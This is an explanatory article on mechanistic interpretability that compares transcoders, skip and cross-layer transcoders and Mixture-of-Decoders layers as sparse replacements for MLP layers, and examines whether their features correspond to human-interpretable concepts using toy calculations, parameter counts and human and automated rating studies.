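# Whether sparse replacements for MLP layers learn human-interpretable concepts

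## Sparse replacements for MLP layers and the claim about concepts

A sparse replacement layer is a layer of artificial neurons that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer, one component of a language model, with only a few units active at a time. Most neurons in the original layer do not match anything a person can name. Researchers hope that the replacement's units will, with one unit representing Polish surnames, for example, and another representing semicolons in academic citations. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

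Papers that use these layers often state the hope as a fact. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) says that "each feature fires on only one concept", where a feature is one unit of the replacement layer. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) makes the slightly weaker claim that each active unit "tends to correspond to a single interpretable concept". Whether either claim is true depends on what it means for a unit to correspond to a concept, which can mean at least four things.

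### What an MLP layer computes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inside the model each token has a vector, a list of numbers, and the model updates this vector block by block. Each block of a transformer, the standard architecture, adds two things to it. An attention layer adds information from other tokens. Then the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") adds something it computes from that one token's vector x:

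MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands x into a longer vector, from 768 numbers to 3,072 in the smallest GPT-2 model. The function σ then acts on each number separately. A simple choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. W₂ projects the result back to the original length, and b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets. Each of the 3,072 numbers in the middle is a neuron. Many recent models use a gated version, in which each neuron is the product of two numbers computed from x, but the overall structure is the same.

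If kᵢ is the i-th row of W₁ and vᵢ is the i-th column of W₂, the layer's output is the sum over all neurons of σ(kᵢ·x + bᵢ) vᵢ, plus the offset b₂. Each neuron therefore has a direction kᵢ that determines which inputs activate it, and a vector vᵢ that it adds to the output in proportion to its activation.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) compared MLP layers to memories with keys and values, and tested which text activates the keys. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most, and had graduate students look for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, though some patterns overlap in meaning, so this is not a count of unrelated concepts. A typical input activated between 10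 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's summed output favoured a next word that no single neuron favoured. Interpreting such a layer neuron by neuron therefore means interpreting hundreds of partial contributions at once, many from neurons with more than one meaning.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it has several unrelated meanings and monosemantic if it has only one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds a causal condition to the usual definition of polysemanticity. The neuron must activate strongly for two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must affect the model's behaviour with respect to both.

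The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to many concepts, is superposition: the model represents many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones. A model could assign each concept one of these directions, and interference would stay small as long as few concepts occur together. Each neuron would then overlap with the directions of many concepts and respond to all of them. This remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every concept, and that the sparse methods described below can find interpretable units even without superposition. Some recent work also finds the original neurons easier to interpret than one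 would expect under superposition.

### The transcoder

If a layer has packed too many concepts into too few neurons, an obvious remedy is to build a wider layer and let only a few units act on each token. The basic design is the transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define by two equations:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

TC(x) = Dz + c

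The first step is the encoder. Each row of the matrix E is one feature's encoder vector, and that feature's entry in z is its activation. The second step is the decoder. Each column of D is one feature's decoder vector. The transcoder sums these vectors, weighted by the features' activations, and adds the offset c. A transcoder has the same structure as an MLP layer but is wider. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) trains transcoders with 24,576 features for GPT-2, whose MLP layers have 3,072 neurons each.

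What makes it sparse is the training. The original model stays frozen. Researchers run text through it, record what enters and leaves the MLP layer, and adjust the transcoder to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the original output and the replacement's output. The second is the sum of all activations, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but that number changes only in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The sum is a workable substitute, but it also penalises the strength of activations, which pushes them below their most accurate values.

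The TopK alternative drops the penalty and trains on the reconstruction term alone. It keeps the K largest entries of z and sets all others to zero. The researcher chooses K instead of tuning λ.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose vectors have two entries instead of 768, and the token is "kowski", the end of a surname, which enters the layer as x = (2, 1). The original MLP layer returns (1, 3). A transcoder with four features, and no offset c, might process the same input like this:

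| Feature | Encoder vector | Bias | Encoder · x + bias | Activation | Decoder vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | (0, 2) | (0, 3) |
| B | (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| C | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| D | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (0.5, 3), so the transcoder misses the true output by (0.5, 0), a squared error of 0.25. The activations sum to 2, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.2 and the total loss is 0.45. Under TopK with K = 1, only feature A would stay active, the output would be (0, 3), and the squared error would rise to 1. In every such layer, fewer active features are easier to read but reproduce the original less well.

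In the toy example, the penalty can also fall without any feature switching off. Halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector cuts the penalty from 0.2 to 0.1 and leaves the output unchanged. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of the decoder vectors.

To interpret the layer on a given sentence, one then checks which features are active, here A and B, and looks up their labels. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes this as the general procedure for what it calls interpretable replacement networks. The resulting interpretation is correct only if the labels are correct.

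Some later designs add a direct linear path from input to output, others let a feature contribute to several layers, and others replace single features with linear maps.

### How a transcoder differs from a sparse autoencoder

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an older, better-known related method. It has the same kind of encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty, but it is trained to reproduce the vector of activations it receives. In the toy case, an SAE trained on the MLP layer's output would receive (1, 3) and return something close to (1, 3). It would not use the layer's input, (2, 1).

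An SAE feature therefore describes what a vector contains, but not how the model computed it. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example. Suppose that, on one sentence, an SAE feature after the MLP layer depends on a feature before the layer that stands for Polish surnames. This does not show whether English surnames would also have activated the later feature, or whether the later feature is inactive on some sentences where the Polish surname feature is active. The MLP layer between the two features is nonlinear, so a connection measured on one sentence may not hold on another.

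With transcoders the connection splits into two factors. The contribution of an earlier feature to a later one, at the same token, is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

Only the first factor, the activation, depends on the text. Suppose feature A has activation 1.5 and decoder vector (0, 2), and a feature in a later layer has encoder vector (0.5, 1). Their dot product is 2, which is fixed for the two features, so on this token A contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3 to the later feature before its bias and ReLU. Paths that run through attention layers need an extra term. This separation was the main reason for building transcoders. It also makes calling a feature a concept more consequential, because a transcoder feature is a proposed step in a computation, with both a condition on the input and an effect on the output.

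### Where the idea came from

The idea appeared in several places before anyone tested it at length. Dunefsky and colleagues credit a 2023 software repository, where it was called "MLP stretchers", and a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024). In the note, the Anthropic team proposed training a sparse model to predict the MLP layer's output from its input. They reported that the features were interpretable, but could not yet say whether they were better or worse than an SAE's.

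The LessWrong forum post *sparse mlp distillation* reported less encouraging results from an independent trial. The trial used a tiny language model trained on children's stories and a replacement layer four times as wide as the original. About 29 percent of the new units, roughly one for each original neuron, nearly copied an original neuron's decoder vector. These copies accounted for most of the reconstruction and were no easier to interpret than the original neurons. The remaining units were sparser and much clearer, though an SAE did better still in the author's ratings. A commenter with a similar setup found that the copies nearly disappeared under a stronger sparsity penalty.

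Dunefsky and colleagues published the first detailed study of the design later in 2024. They trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that transcoders balanced sparsity and accuracy at least as well as SAEs. They cautioned that they had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders.

### Two measures of accuracy

Accuracy has two meanings in this literature. The first is low reconstruction error, where the error is the distance between the original layer's output and the replacement's. Researchers usually report it as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error summed over many tokens, divided by the summed squared distance of the original layer's outputs from their average. A perfect copy scores 0, a layer that returned the average output for every token would score 1, and a worse replacement would score above 1.

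Replacement loss measures how replacing an MLP layer affects the whole model's predictions. Dunefsky and colleagues ran the original model on a large body of text and recorded its cross-entropy, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token. They then replaced the MLP layer with the transcoder, ran the same text, and took the difference. For scale, they also recorded the loss with the layer's output fixed at its average. Other researchers compare the two models' predictions directly, for example by the KL divergence, which measures how much one set of next-token probabilities differs from another. One can also replace all the MLP layers with sparse layers at once, which gives what *Circuit Tracing* calls a replacement model.

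Reconstruction error and KL divergence can disagree. Reconstruction error weights errors in every direction equally, but the model's later layers may be sensitive to some directions and almost unaffected by others. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports cases where one replacement had lower KL divergence than another but higher reconstruction error.

Oldfield and colleagues argue that accuracy matters for interpretation as well as for practical use, because a layer that copies the original badly may have missed what was worth finding in it. That is a fair point, but neither measure shows whether a person can understand a single feature.

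### Four things that "this feature is a concept" can mean

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. They add that it need not have a natural description in human language. A feature could therefore be a genuine unit of the model's computation and still be nothing anyone can name. For concepts that people can name, the statement covers four separate claims:

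1. The feature's activations fit a short description.
2. The feature fires on a named concept and on little else, which is what "specialised" means.
3. The feature changes the model's output as its description suggests.
4. The original MLP layer itself computes with the feature.

To find out whether a feature has a short description, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it and tries to state a rule. Dunefsky and colleagues used a stricter test, which they called a blind case study. For one feature in a GPT-2 transcoder, they traced its connections back through earlier layers without looking at the texts that activate it. They found features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket, and guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in bracketed citations. When they then looked at the top activating texts, they did find semicolons in strings such as "(Poeck,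 1969; Rinn, 1984)". A correct guess made beforehand is stronger evidence than a pattern spotted afterwards, because patterns are easy to find. The students who worked for Geva and colleagues found at least one in every ordinary neuron they examined.

Specialisation is harder to establish, because it requires naming the concept correctly and counting both false positives and misses. Dunefsky and colleagues, for example, calculated from the weights which tokens would most directly activate one early GPT-2 feature. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which they took to mean that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames. But "chenko" is a typical Ukrainian ending and "oglu" a Turkic one, so "surname endings from eastern Europe and its neighbours" would fit the list better. The list also doesn't show whether the feature fires on a Polish name without such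 an ending, like Nowak. Testing that requires labelled texts, and the standard method is sparse probing, which measures how well one feature, or a few, can sort texts by a concept. Even a good score is not conclusive. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that probes on single neurons could detect particular two-word phrases very accurately, although the neurons' strongest activations almost never fell on those phrases.

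Measuring a feature's effect on the output requires an intervention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes the usual method, which is to change the feature's activation from z to z′, multiply the difference by the decoder, and add the result to the original MLP layer's output while the model runs. Switching off feature A in the toy case means adding −1.5 × (0, 2) = (0, −3) to the true output (1, 3), which leaves (1, 0). The part of the output that the transcoder failed to reproduce is unchanged. Barez and colleagues list three checks: whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone is enough to produce the concept, and whether the effect is confined to that concept. Unlike reading and probing, these steering and ablation experiments provide causal evidence about the original model. However, they test how later layers respond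 when a researcher adds or removes a vector, and the MLP layer may never handle that vector as a separate unit.

Whether a transcoder works the same way as the MLP it replaces is the hardest of the four claims to establish, because the training loss refers only to the layer's inputs and outputs. In the toy case, the transcoder had to come close to (1, 3), regardless of how the original neurons had produced it. *sparse mlp distillation* assumes that two MLPs with the same input-output behaviour are likely "doing the same thing" and using the same features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports an objection from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, that a transcoder can predict the output accurately by using shortcuts or memorised cases. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread says that transcoders have limited room to diverge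 from the original computation, since each replaces a single step and has only one nonlinearity, but that they still can and do.

So this claim needs its own evidence. One approach is to build a model whose true components are known in advance, as *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does, and see whether a transcoder recovers them. For ordinary models, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether small changes to the input move the transcoder's output in the same way as the original layer's, whether the same features return when training restarts from different random values, and whether features line up with individual neurons. The second test corresponds to the theoretical question of whether the data determine one set of features or allow many equally good ones. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features stay the same between training runs.

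Anthropic ran into this difficulty early, in small networks that classify handwritten digits. Sparse dictionaries trained on these networks gave features that were easy to interpret. Each matched a particular way of drawing a digit, and a feature for "0" raised the network's score for "0". But the team saw no clear sign that these were "true features" of the network rather than just clusters of similar images.

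## Four designs for a sparse replacement layer

Each feature of a transcoder can write only one fixed vector to the output, which limits how well a sparse layer can imitate an MLP layer. The skip transcoder and the Mixture of Decoders (MxD) are meant to loosen that limit, while the cross-layer transcoder is meant mainly to shorten the chains of features that a person has to read. Each design also changes what a unit is, and therefore what it would mean for a unit to be a concept.

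### The limit that sparsity imposes

With K features active, a transcoder's output is the offset c plus a weighted sum of K decoder vectors. While the same K features stay active, the output can vary only within a K-dimensional subspace shifted by c. For GPT-2 with K = 32, that is at most 32 of 768 dimensions. Oldfield and colleagues argue that this may prevent transcoders from copying MLP layers faithfully at the small values of K that make a layer readable.

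The limit is less strict than it may seem, because different tokens can activate different features and so use different subspaces. With 24,576 features, there are about 10¹⁰⁵ possible sets of 32. The problem is that the decoder vectors are fixed, and the layer has to reuse them on a great many tokens. The toy transcoder has no offset, so with K = 1 its output is a multiple of (0, 2) whenever A is the one active feature. The first entry is therefore zero even for "kowski", where the original layer returned (1, 3).

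The same limit applies to the layer's Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in output for any small change in input. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues point out in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that a transcoder's Jacobian has a rank no higher than the number of active features. The Jacobian of GPT-2's original layer can have a rank of up to 768.

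A transcoder can compensate by using more features, each covering a narrower range of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues saw this in arithmetic, where transcoders represented addition with features for individual sums, such as 6 + 9 ending in 5. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that one simple transformation can add many pairs. The "6 + 9" feature is very easy to label, but a list of such features may not show how the model adds.

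### The skip transcoder

The cheapest remedy is a linear path that bypasses the features. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose proposed this design in 2025:

STC(x) = Dz + Sx + c

The sparse activations z are the same as in a transcoder, and S is a square matrix trained along with the other parameters. For GPT-2, S has 768 × 768 entries, which adds about 1.6 percent to the transcoder's parameters. D and S start at zero and c starts at the average of the original layer's outputs, so the new layer initially returns that average for every token.

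Since S can have full rank, the output can now vary in all 768 dimensions. But S is the same for every token, so any departure from a single linear map still has to come from the K active features. In the toy case, the transcoder's output was off by (0.5, 0) on the input (2, 1). A matrix S with 0.25 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere would correct that error. It would also add a quarter of the first input entry to the first output entry on every other token, and the features would have to cancel that addition wherever it was wrong.

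However, part of the output then comes from the term Sx rather than from any feature. This term contributes on every token and has no activating texts to label. A skip transcoder's features describe how the layer differs from a linear map, so labeling all of them would still leave part of what the layer does undescribed.

### The cross-layer transcoder

Similar features often appear in several successive layers. A diagram that traces one prediction through the model then fills up with near copies, which Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, name as a major limitation of ordinary transcoders. The cross-layer transcoder, which Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, lets a feature write to its own MLP layer and to all later ones, so that one copy can be enough. For layer ℓ the equations are

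aˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡxˡ)

ŷˡ = Dˡ←¹a¹ + Dˡ←²a² + … + Dˡ←ˡaˡ

with the superscript l standing for ℓ. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The matrix Dˡ←ᵐ holds the vectors that the features of layer m write to layer ℓ. The reconstruction of the third MLP layer, for instance, is the sum of what features in layers 1, 2 and 3 write to it. If every feature wrote only to its own layer, the result would be a separate transcoder for each layer, which is why *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) calls the standard transcoder a degenerate case of this design.

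The Anthropic team trained all layers together to minimize the squared error summed over layers plus a sparsity penalty. For each feature, the penalty is λ tanh(s·‖d‖·a), where a is the feature's activation, ‖d‖ is the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors, and s is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty grows little when an already strongly active feature becomes more active. The penalty depends on the product of ‖d‖ and a, so the norms of the decoder vectors don't need to be fixed.

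This design loosens the rank limit for later layers. If 32 features are active in each layer, the reconstruction of GPT-2's twelfth MLP layer can combine up to 384 decoder vectors. But only 32 of those vectors belong to features that read the twelfth layer's own input, so the response to a change in that input is as restricted as before.

The cost is size. Barez and colleagues count L encoders and L(L + 1)/2 decoders for a model with L layers. If the vectors have d entries and each layer has e × d features, the number of parameters, leaving out biases, is

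(e d² / 2)(L² + 3L)

For GPT-2, with 12 layers, d = 768 and e = 32, this comes to about 1.7 billion parameters, nearly 14 times the size of GPT-2. Twelve separate transcoders of the same width would need about 450 million. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and roughly one billion parameters. With 65,536 features per layer, the transcoder has about 20 billion parameters by the same formula.

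Trained features use the extra decoders. In cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the share of each feature's squared decoder length that goes to layers after the feature's own. For most features it was over 80 percent, roughly what an even spread across decoders would give (94 percent for a feature in the first of 16 layers and 75 percent for one in the thirteenth). In late layers, they found a distinct group of features for which this share was only about half, and the encoders of these features matched an original neuron.

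A cross-layer feature thus has one condition for being active but a separate effect on each layer it writes to, and these effects need not resemble each other. A label that fits the feature's effect on the next layer may not fit its effect ten layers later. Letting a feature write so far ahead can also hide intermediate steps. Suppose the original model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. An early feature that detects A could write C directly, and B would be missing from the explanation. The penalty somewhat favors this shortcut, because giving an active feature a second decoder vector of equal length multiplies ‖d‖ by only about 1.4, while activating another feature adds a new term.

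### The Mixture of Decoders

An MxD keeps the dense hidden layer of the original MLP and makes the output matrix sparse instead. Its units, called experts, are whole linear maps. In the notation of Oldfield and colleagues, without biases, the layer computes

a = TopK(Gᵀx)

z = φ(Eᵀx)

MxD(x) = Σₙ aₙ Wₙᵀz

The gate matrix G has one column for each expert, and TopK leaves K experts active. The vector z is dense and has as many entries as the original layer has neurons, which is 3,072 for GPT-2. The function φ is the original layer's activation function. For a model with gated MLPs, the replacement layer computes z with the gated formula instead. Each active expert n multiplies z by its own matrix Wₙ, and the layer adds the results, weighted by the coefficients aₙ.

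Each Wₙ has 3,072 × 768 entries, about 2.4 million. Oldfield and colleagues used 21,490 experts for GPT-2, and storing their matrices in full would take about 51 billion parameters for a single layer, some 400 times the size of the whole model. For Llama-3.2-3B they put the figure at 2.16 trillion. They avoid this by building all the matrices from two small ones:

Wₙ = D diag(cₙ)

Here D is a 3,072 × 768 matrix that all experts share. It has one row per hidden unit, so it is transposed relative to a transcoder's D. The vector cₙ, the n-th row of a matrix C, has 768 entries and belongs to expert n alone. It is unrelated to the offset c. The matrix diag(cₙ) has cₙ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by it rescales each column of D by the matching entry of cₙ.

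For GPT-2 the budget then matches a transcoder's almost exactly:

| | Transcoder, 24,576 features | MxD, 21,490 experts |
|---|---|---|
| What decides which units are active | encoder: 18,874,368 | gate G: 16,504,320 |
| What belongs to each unit's output | decoder: 18,874,368 | C: 16,504,320 |
| Shared by all units | none | E and D: 4,718,592 |
| Total | 37,748,736 | 37,727,232 |

Each expert has 1,536 parameters, 768 in the gate and 768 in C, the same number as one transcoder feature. The shared matrices E and D together have as many parameters as 3,072 features, so the MxD has about that many fewer units than the transcoder.

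#### Why each expert keeps its rank

Oldfield and colleagues prove that this saving does not lower the rank of the experts. If cₙ has no zero entries, then

rank(Wₙ) = rank(D)

Multiplying a matrix by another cannot raise its rank, so rank(Wₙ) ≤ rank(D). If diag(cₙ) has no zeros on its diagonal, it has an inverse, so D = Wₙ diag(cₙ)⁻¹, and the same rule gives rank(D) ≤ rank(Wₙ). D can have rank 768, as can the output matrix of the original layer, so every expert can too. In trained layers from four language models, the first 2,000 experts had on average 99 percent of the highest possible rank.

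The lemma applies to each expert separately and doesn't establish how much the experts differ. All 21,490 matrices are the same matrix D with its columns rescaled. An expert can therefore change the direction of one hidden unit's output only by applying the same rescaling to the outputs of all the other hidden units.

#### The forward pass

The shared structure also makes the layer cheap to run. Row h of Wₙ is cₙ * dₕ, where dₕ is row h of D and * multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The layer's output is therefore a double sum over experts and hidden units, which separates into two factors:

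Σₙ Σₕ aₙ zₕ (cₙ * dₕ) = (Σₙ aₙcₙ) * (Σₕ zₕdₕ) = (Cᵀa) * (Dᵀz)

The layer computes a dense base vector Dᵀz, which does not depend on the gate, and multiplies each of the vector's 768 entries by a number that the active experts jointly determine. It therefore never has to build any expert's matrix.

In the toy case, suppose the base vector for the token "kowski" is (2, 3), and one expert is active with coefficient 1 and scaling vector (0.5, 1). The output is (1, 3), the same as the original layer's. On another token, the same expert may be active with the same coefficient but a base vector of (4, −1), which gives an output of (2, −1). The expert therefore pushes the second entry up on one token and down on the other, whereas transcoder feature A can only add more or less of (0, 2).

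This lets an MxD avoid the rank limit. For each token, its output is still a sum of K vectors, one per active expert, but those vectors change from token to token.

#### Related designs

At about the same time, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a closely related design, the sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT). Each of its units applies a matrix UₜVₜ directly to the layer's input x, with no dense hidden layer. The matrices share no parameters, and to keep their size manageable the team limited their ranks, from 32 in the largest group to 512 in the smallest. They suspect that low rank encourages units with narrower and more interpretable roles than MxD experts have, but say that comparing the two will take more work.

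*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) proposes that MLP layers in trained language models are already close to sparse mixtures of experts. In its experiments, mixtures of experts trained to imitate existing MLP layers, including the middle layer of Pythia-410M, approximated those layers well with fewer active parameters. This makes it more plausible that an MxD's structure resembles something in the original layer, although a good approximation does not show that the original layer has the same experts.

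### The shared expert

Oldfield and colleagues found that one expert in their trained MxD layers ranked first on every token of a test prompt, although they had not designed the layers to treat any expert differently. They interpret this "shared expert" as a common base transformation, which leaves the other K − 1 active experts to handle what is specific to each token. They compare its role to that of the linear path in a skip transcoder. Some large mixture-of-experts models include shared experts by design, for the same reason.

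The shared expert is active on every token, so it does not stand for a specialised concept and is an exception to the claim that each unit fires on one concept. It is a less harmless exception than the offset c, because it can compute far more than an offset or a linear path can. If its coefficient were 1 on every token, its scaling vector contained only ones, and E and D matched the original weights, this one expert would be the original MLP layer, including its polysemantic neurons. The reconstruction would then be perfect without any specialised units.

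The reconstruction loss does not rule this out. Oldfield and colleagues report that very few experts stay inactive, so the trained layers use the others as well. But how often an expert is active does not show how much of the output it accounts for.

Oldfield and colleagues largely prevented the shared expert from appearing by drawing the number of active experts at random between 16 and 48 during training, instead of fixing it at 32. The reconstruction error stayed about the same in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. Random sampling is therefore a good way to train an MxD that will be interpreted expert by expert.

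### What a feature is in each design

The word "feature" covers rather different objects in these four designs:

| Design | When a unit is active | What it adds to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | its encoder vector matches the input | one fixed vector, scaled by the activation |
| Skip transcoder | as in a transcoder | one fixed vector; a linear map adds more on every token |
| Cross-layer transcoder | its encoder vector matches the input of its own layer | a fixed vector for its own layer and one for each later layer |
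| MxD | its gate vector matches the input | the token's base vector, rescaled entry by entry |

A full description of a transcoder feature consists of a condition and an effect that both hold on every text. An MxD expert has the same kind of condition, but its effect depends on z. Its connections to later features therefore have no fixed strength that one could read from the weights, so it lacks the main advantage that transcoders were built to provide. When steering, Oldfield and colleagues strengthen a transcoder feature by adding a multiple of its decoder vector, which is the same at every token, to the layer's output. To strengthen an expert, they add a multiple of Wₙᵀz, which they must recompute for each token.

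So a label drawn from the texts that activate an expert describes its gate, not its output. "Active on punctuation" may accurately describe when an expert contributes, but two experts with that label could rescale the base vector in opposite ways. The scaling vector cₙ stays fixed, but it only lists which of the 768 output entries the expert strengthens or weakens, and a single entry need not correspond to anything a person can name.

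An operation may still be the better unit for some computations. Barez and colleagues give "add 3" and "rotate a vector" as examples of steps that are more natural to describe as transformations than as features. One such transformation could replace a list of features for individual sums, if a person could recognise it from its matrix.

The experience of Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic with MOLT suggests that this is difficult. They found the activation conditions of their transforms about as interpretable as those of transcoder features. One transform was active on full stops, for example, and another on Spanish text. To find out what the transforms did, they trained SAEs on the model's activations before and after the layer and listed the pairs of SAE features that each transform connected most strongly, but they found these lists hard to interpret. Tracing individual prompts worked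 better and revealed some transforms with a recognisable function, but also many that were active on words like "is" and had no clear role. In one case a "France" transform connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature, so its label added nothing to what the two features already showed.

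## What people and language models see in the features

In two studies, a person read the texts that most activate transcoder and SAE features and looked for a pattern, without knowing which method had produced each feature. Their results differ on how many features make sense and what sort of features those are. Because a single layer can have more than 100,000 features, language models now do most of this reading, and their scores also differ from study to study.

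### Two blind ratings

In 2024 Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 random features from a transcoder at layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE at the same layer. They shuffled the features together, looked at the web texts that activated each one most, and recorded whether there seemed to be a pattern. They checked where each feature came from only after rating all 100.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on layer 13 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. One author read the ten texts that activated each feature most strongly and sorted the features into three groups. Superficial features respond to surface patterns such as the word "the", punctuation or digits. Conceptual features respond to something that spans several tokens, such as a topic or a sentiment. Uninterpretable features show no clear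 pattern.

| Test | Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, 2024 | interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| | possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| | uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 2025 | superficial | 16 | 6 |
| | conceptual | 11 | 9 |
| | uninterpretable | 23 | 35 |

With 50 features per method, chance alone would often produce a gap of three, so the 2024 test gives no reason to prefer either method. The 2025 gap, 27 interpretable transcoder features against 15 for the SAE, is less likely to be due to chance. The tests disagree more about how many features are interpretable overall. The 2024 rater found only one transcoder feature in 50 uninterpretable, and the 2025 rater found 23.

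The tests used different models and layers, and only the 2024 rater could put a doubtful feature under "possibly". The published numbers can't show how much each difference contributes to the gap between the results. Each study also had a single rater, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from one rater being more lenient than the other.

The two studies also had opposite results on surface patterns. Among their interpretable features, Dunefsky and colleagues counted 6 "context-free" ones in the transcoder and 16 in the SAE. These features seemed to fire on one token whatever surrounded it. Ye and colleagues counted 16 superficial features in the transcoder and 6 in the SAE.

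The placement of the SAEs may be part of the explanation. The 2024 SAE was trained on the MLP layer's input, which still carries much information about the current token. An SAE has to reconstruct all of its input, so it needs features for individual tokens. The 2025 SAE was trained on the MLP's output, which may carry less of this information. That could explain the drop in the SAE's count, but not the rise in the transcoder's. The two categories also differ slightly. A feature for semicolons in academic citations is not context-free, since it doesn't activate on most semicolons, but a rater could still classify it as punctuation.

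In Ye and colleagues' ratings, the transcoder's advantage comes almost entirely from superficial features. The two methods are nearly equal on conceptual features, at 11 and 9. Whether a feature for the word "the" counts as a concept is partly a matter of definition. Such a feature is specialised and easy to recognise, but a researcher learns little more from it than from the token itself.

In the same study, the rater also guessed which of four sources each feature came from, two of which were versions of the original neurons. The rater was right for 18 percent of transcoder features and 13 percent of SAE features, while random guessing would be right about 25 percent of the time. The two kinds of feature looked alike, at least to this rater.

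### How a language model scores a description

Researchers at OpenAI introduced automated scoring for neurons in 2023. Most transcoder studies use the version from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model carries out both stages.

The first stage produces a description. The researchers run the original model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. They give a second model, the explainer, 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. The explainer outputs a phrase such as "Polish surnames".

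In the second stage, another model, the scorer, receives the description and tries to predict the feature's behaviour on new passages. It can do this in three main ways:

- In detection, the scorer reads a passage and answers whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
- In fuzzing, the passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer answers whether the marked tokens fit the description. In active passages the marks are on tokens that activate the feature, and in inactive passages they are on other tokens.
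- In simulation, the scorer predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

A description can score well on detection even if it misses many of the passages where the feature is active. Suppose the description is "Polish surnames", but the feature fires on surnames from all over eastern Europe. The test has 50 active and 50 inactive passages, and 30 of the active ones contain a Polish name. The scorer accepts those 30, wrongly rejects the other 20, and correctly rejects 48 of the inactive passages. Its detection accuracy is (30 + 48)/100, or 78 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

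Simulation is stricter than detection about position. If the true activations on four tokens are (0, 0, 4, 0), a prediction of (0, 0, 10, 0) has a correlation of 1, because correlation does not depend on scale. A prediction of (0, 10, 0, 0), one token too early, has a correlation of −1/3, though detection would count the same passage as correct. Simulation also costs more. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B cost about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing, and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation.

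In one SAE, for example, the description "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. A description that amounted to "nouns referring to people, places, ideas or concepts" scored 0.68 and 0.56.

Human ratings agree reasonably well with these scores, though the two could still differ on many individual features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues had people rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 passages. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

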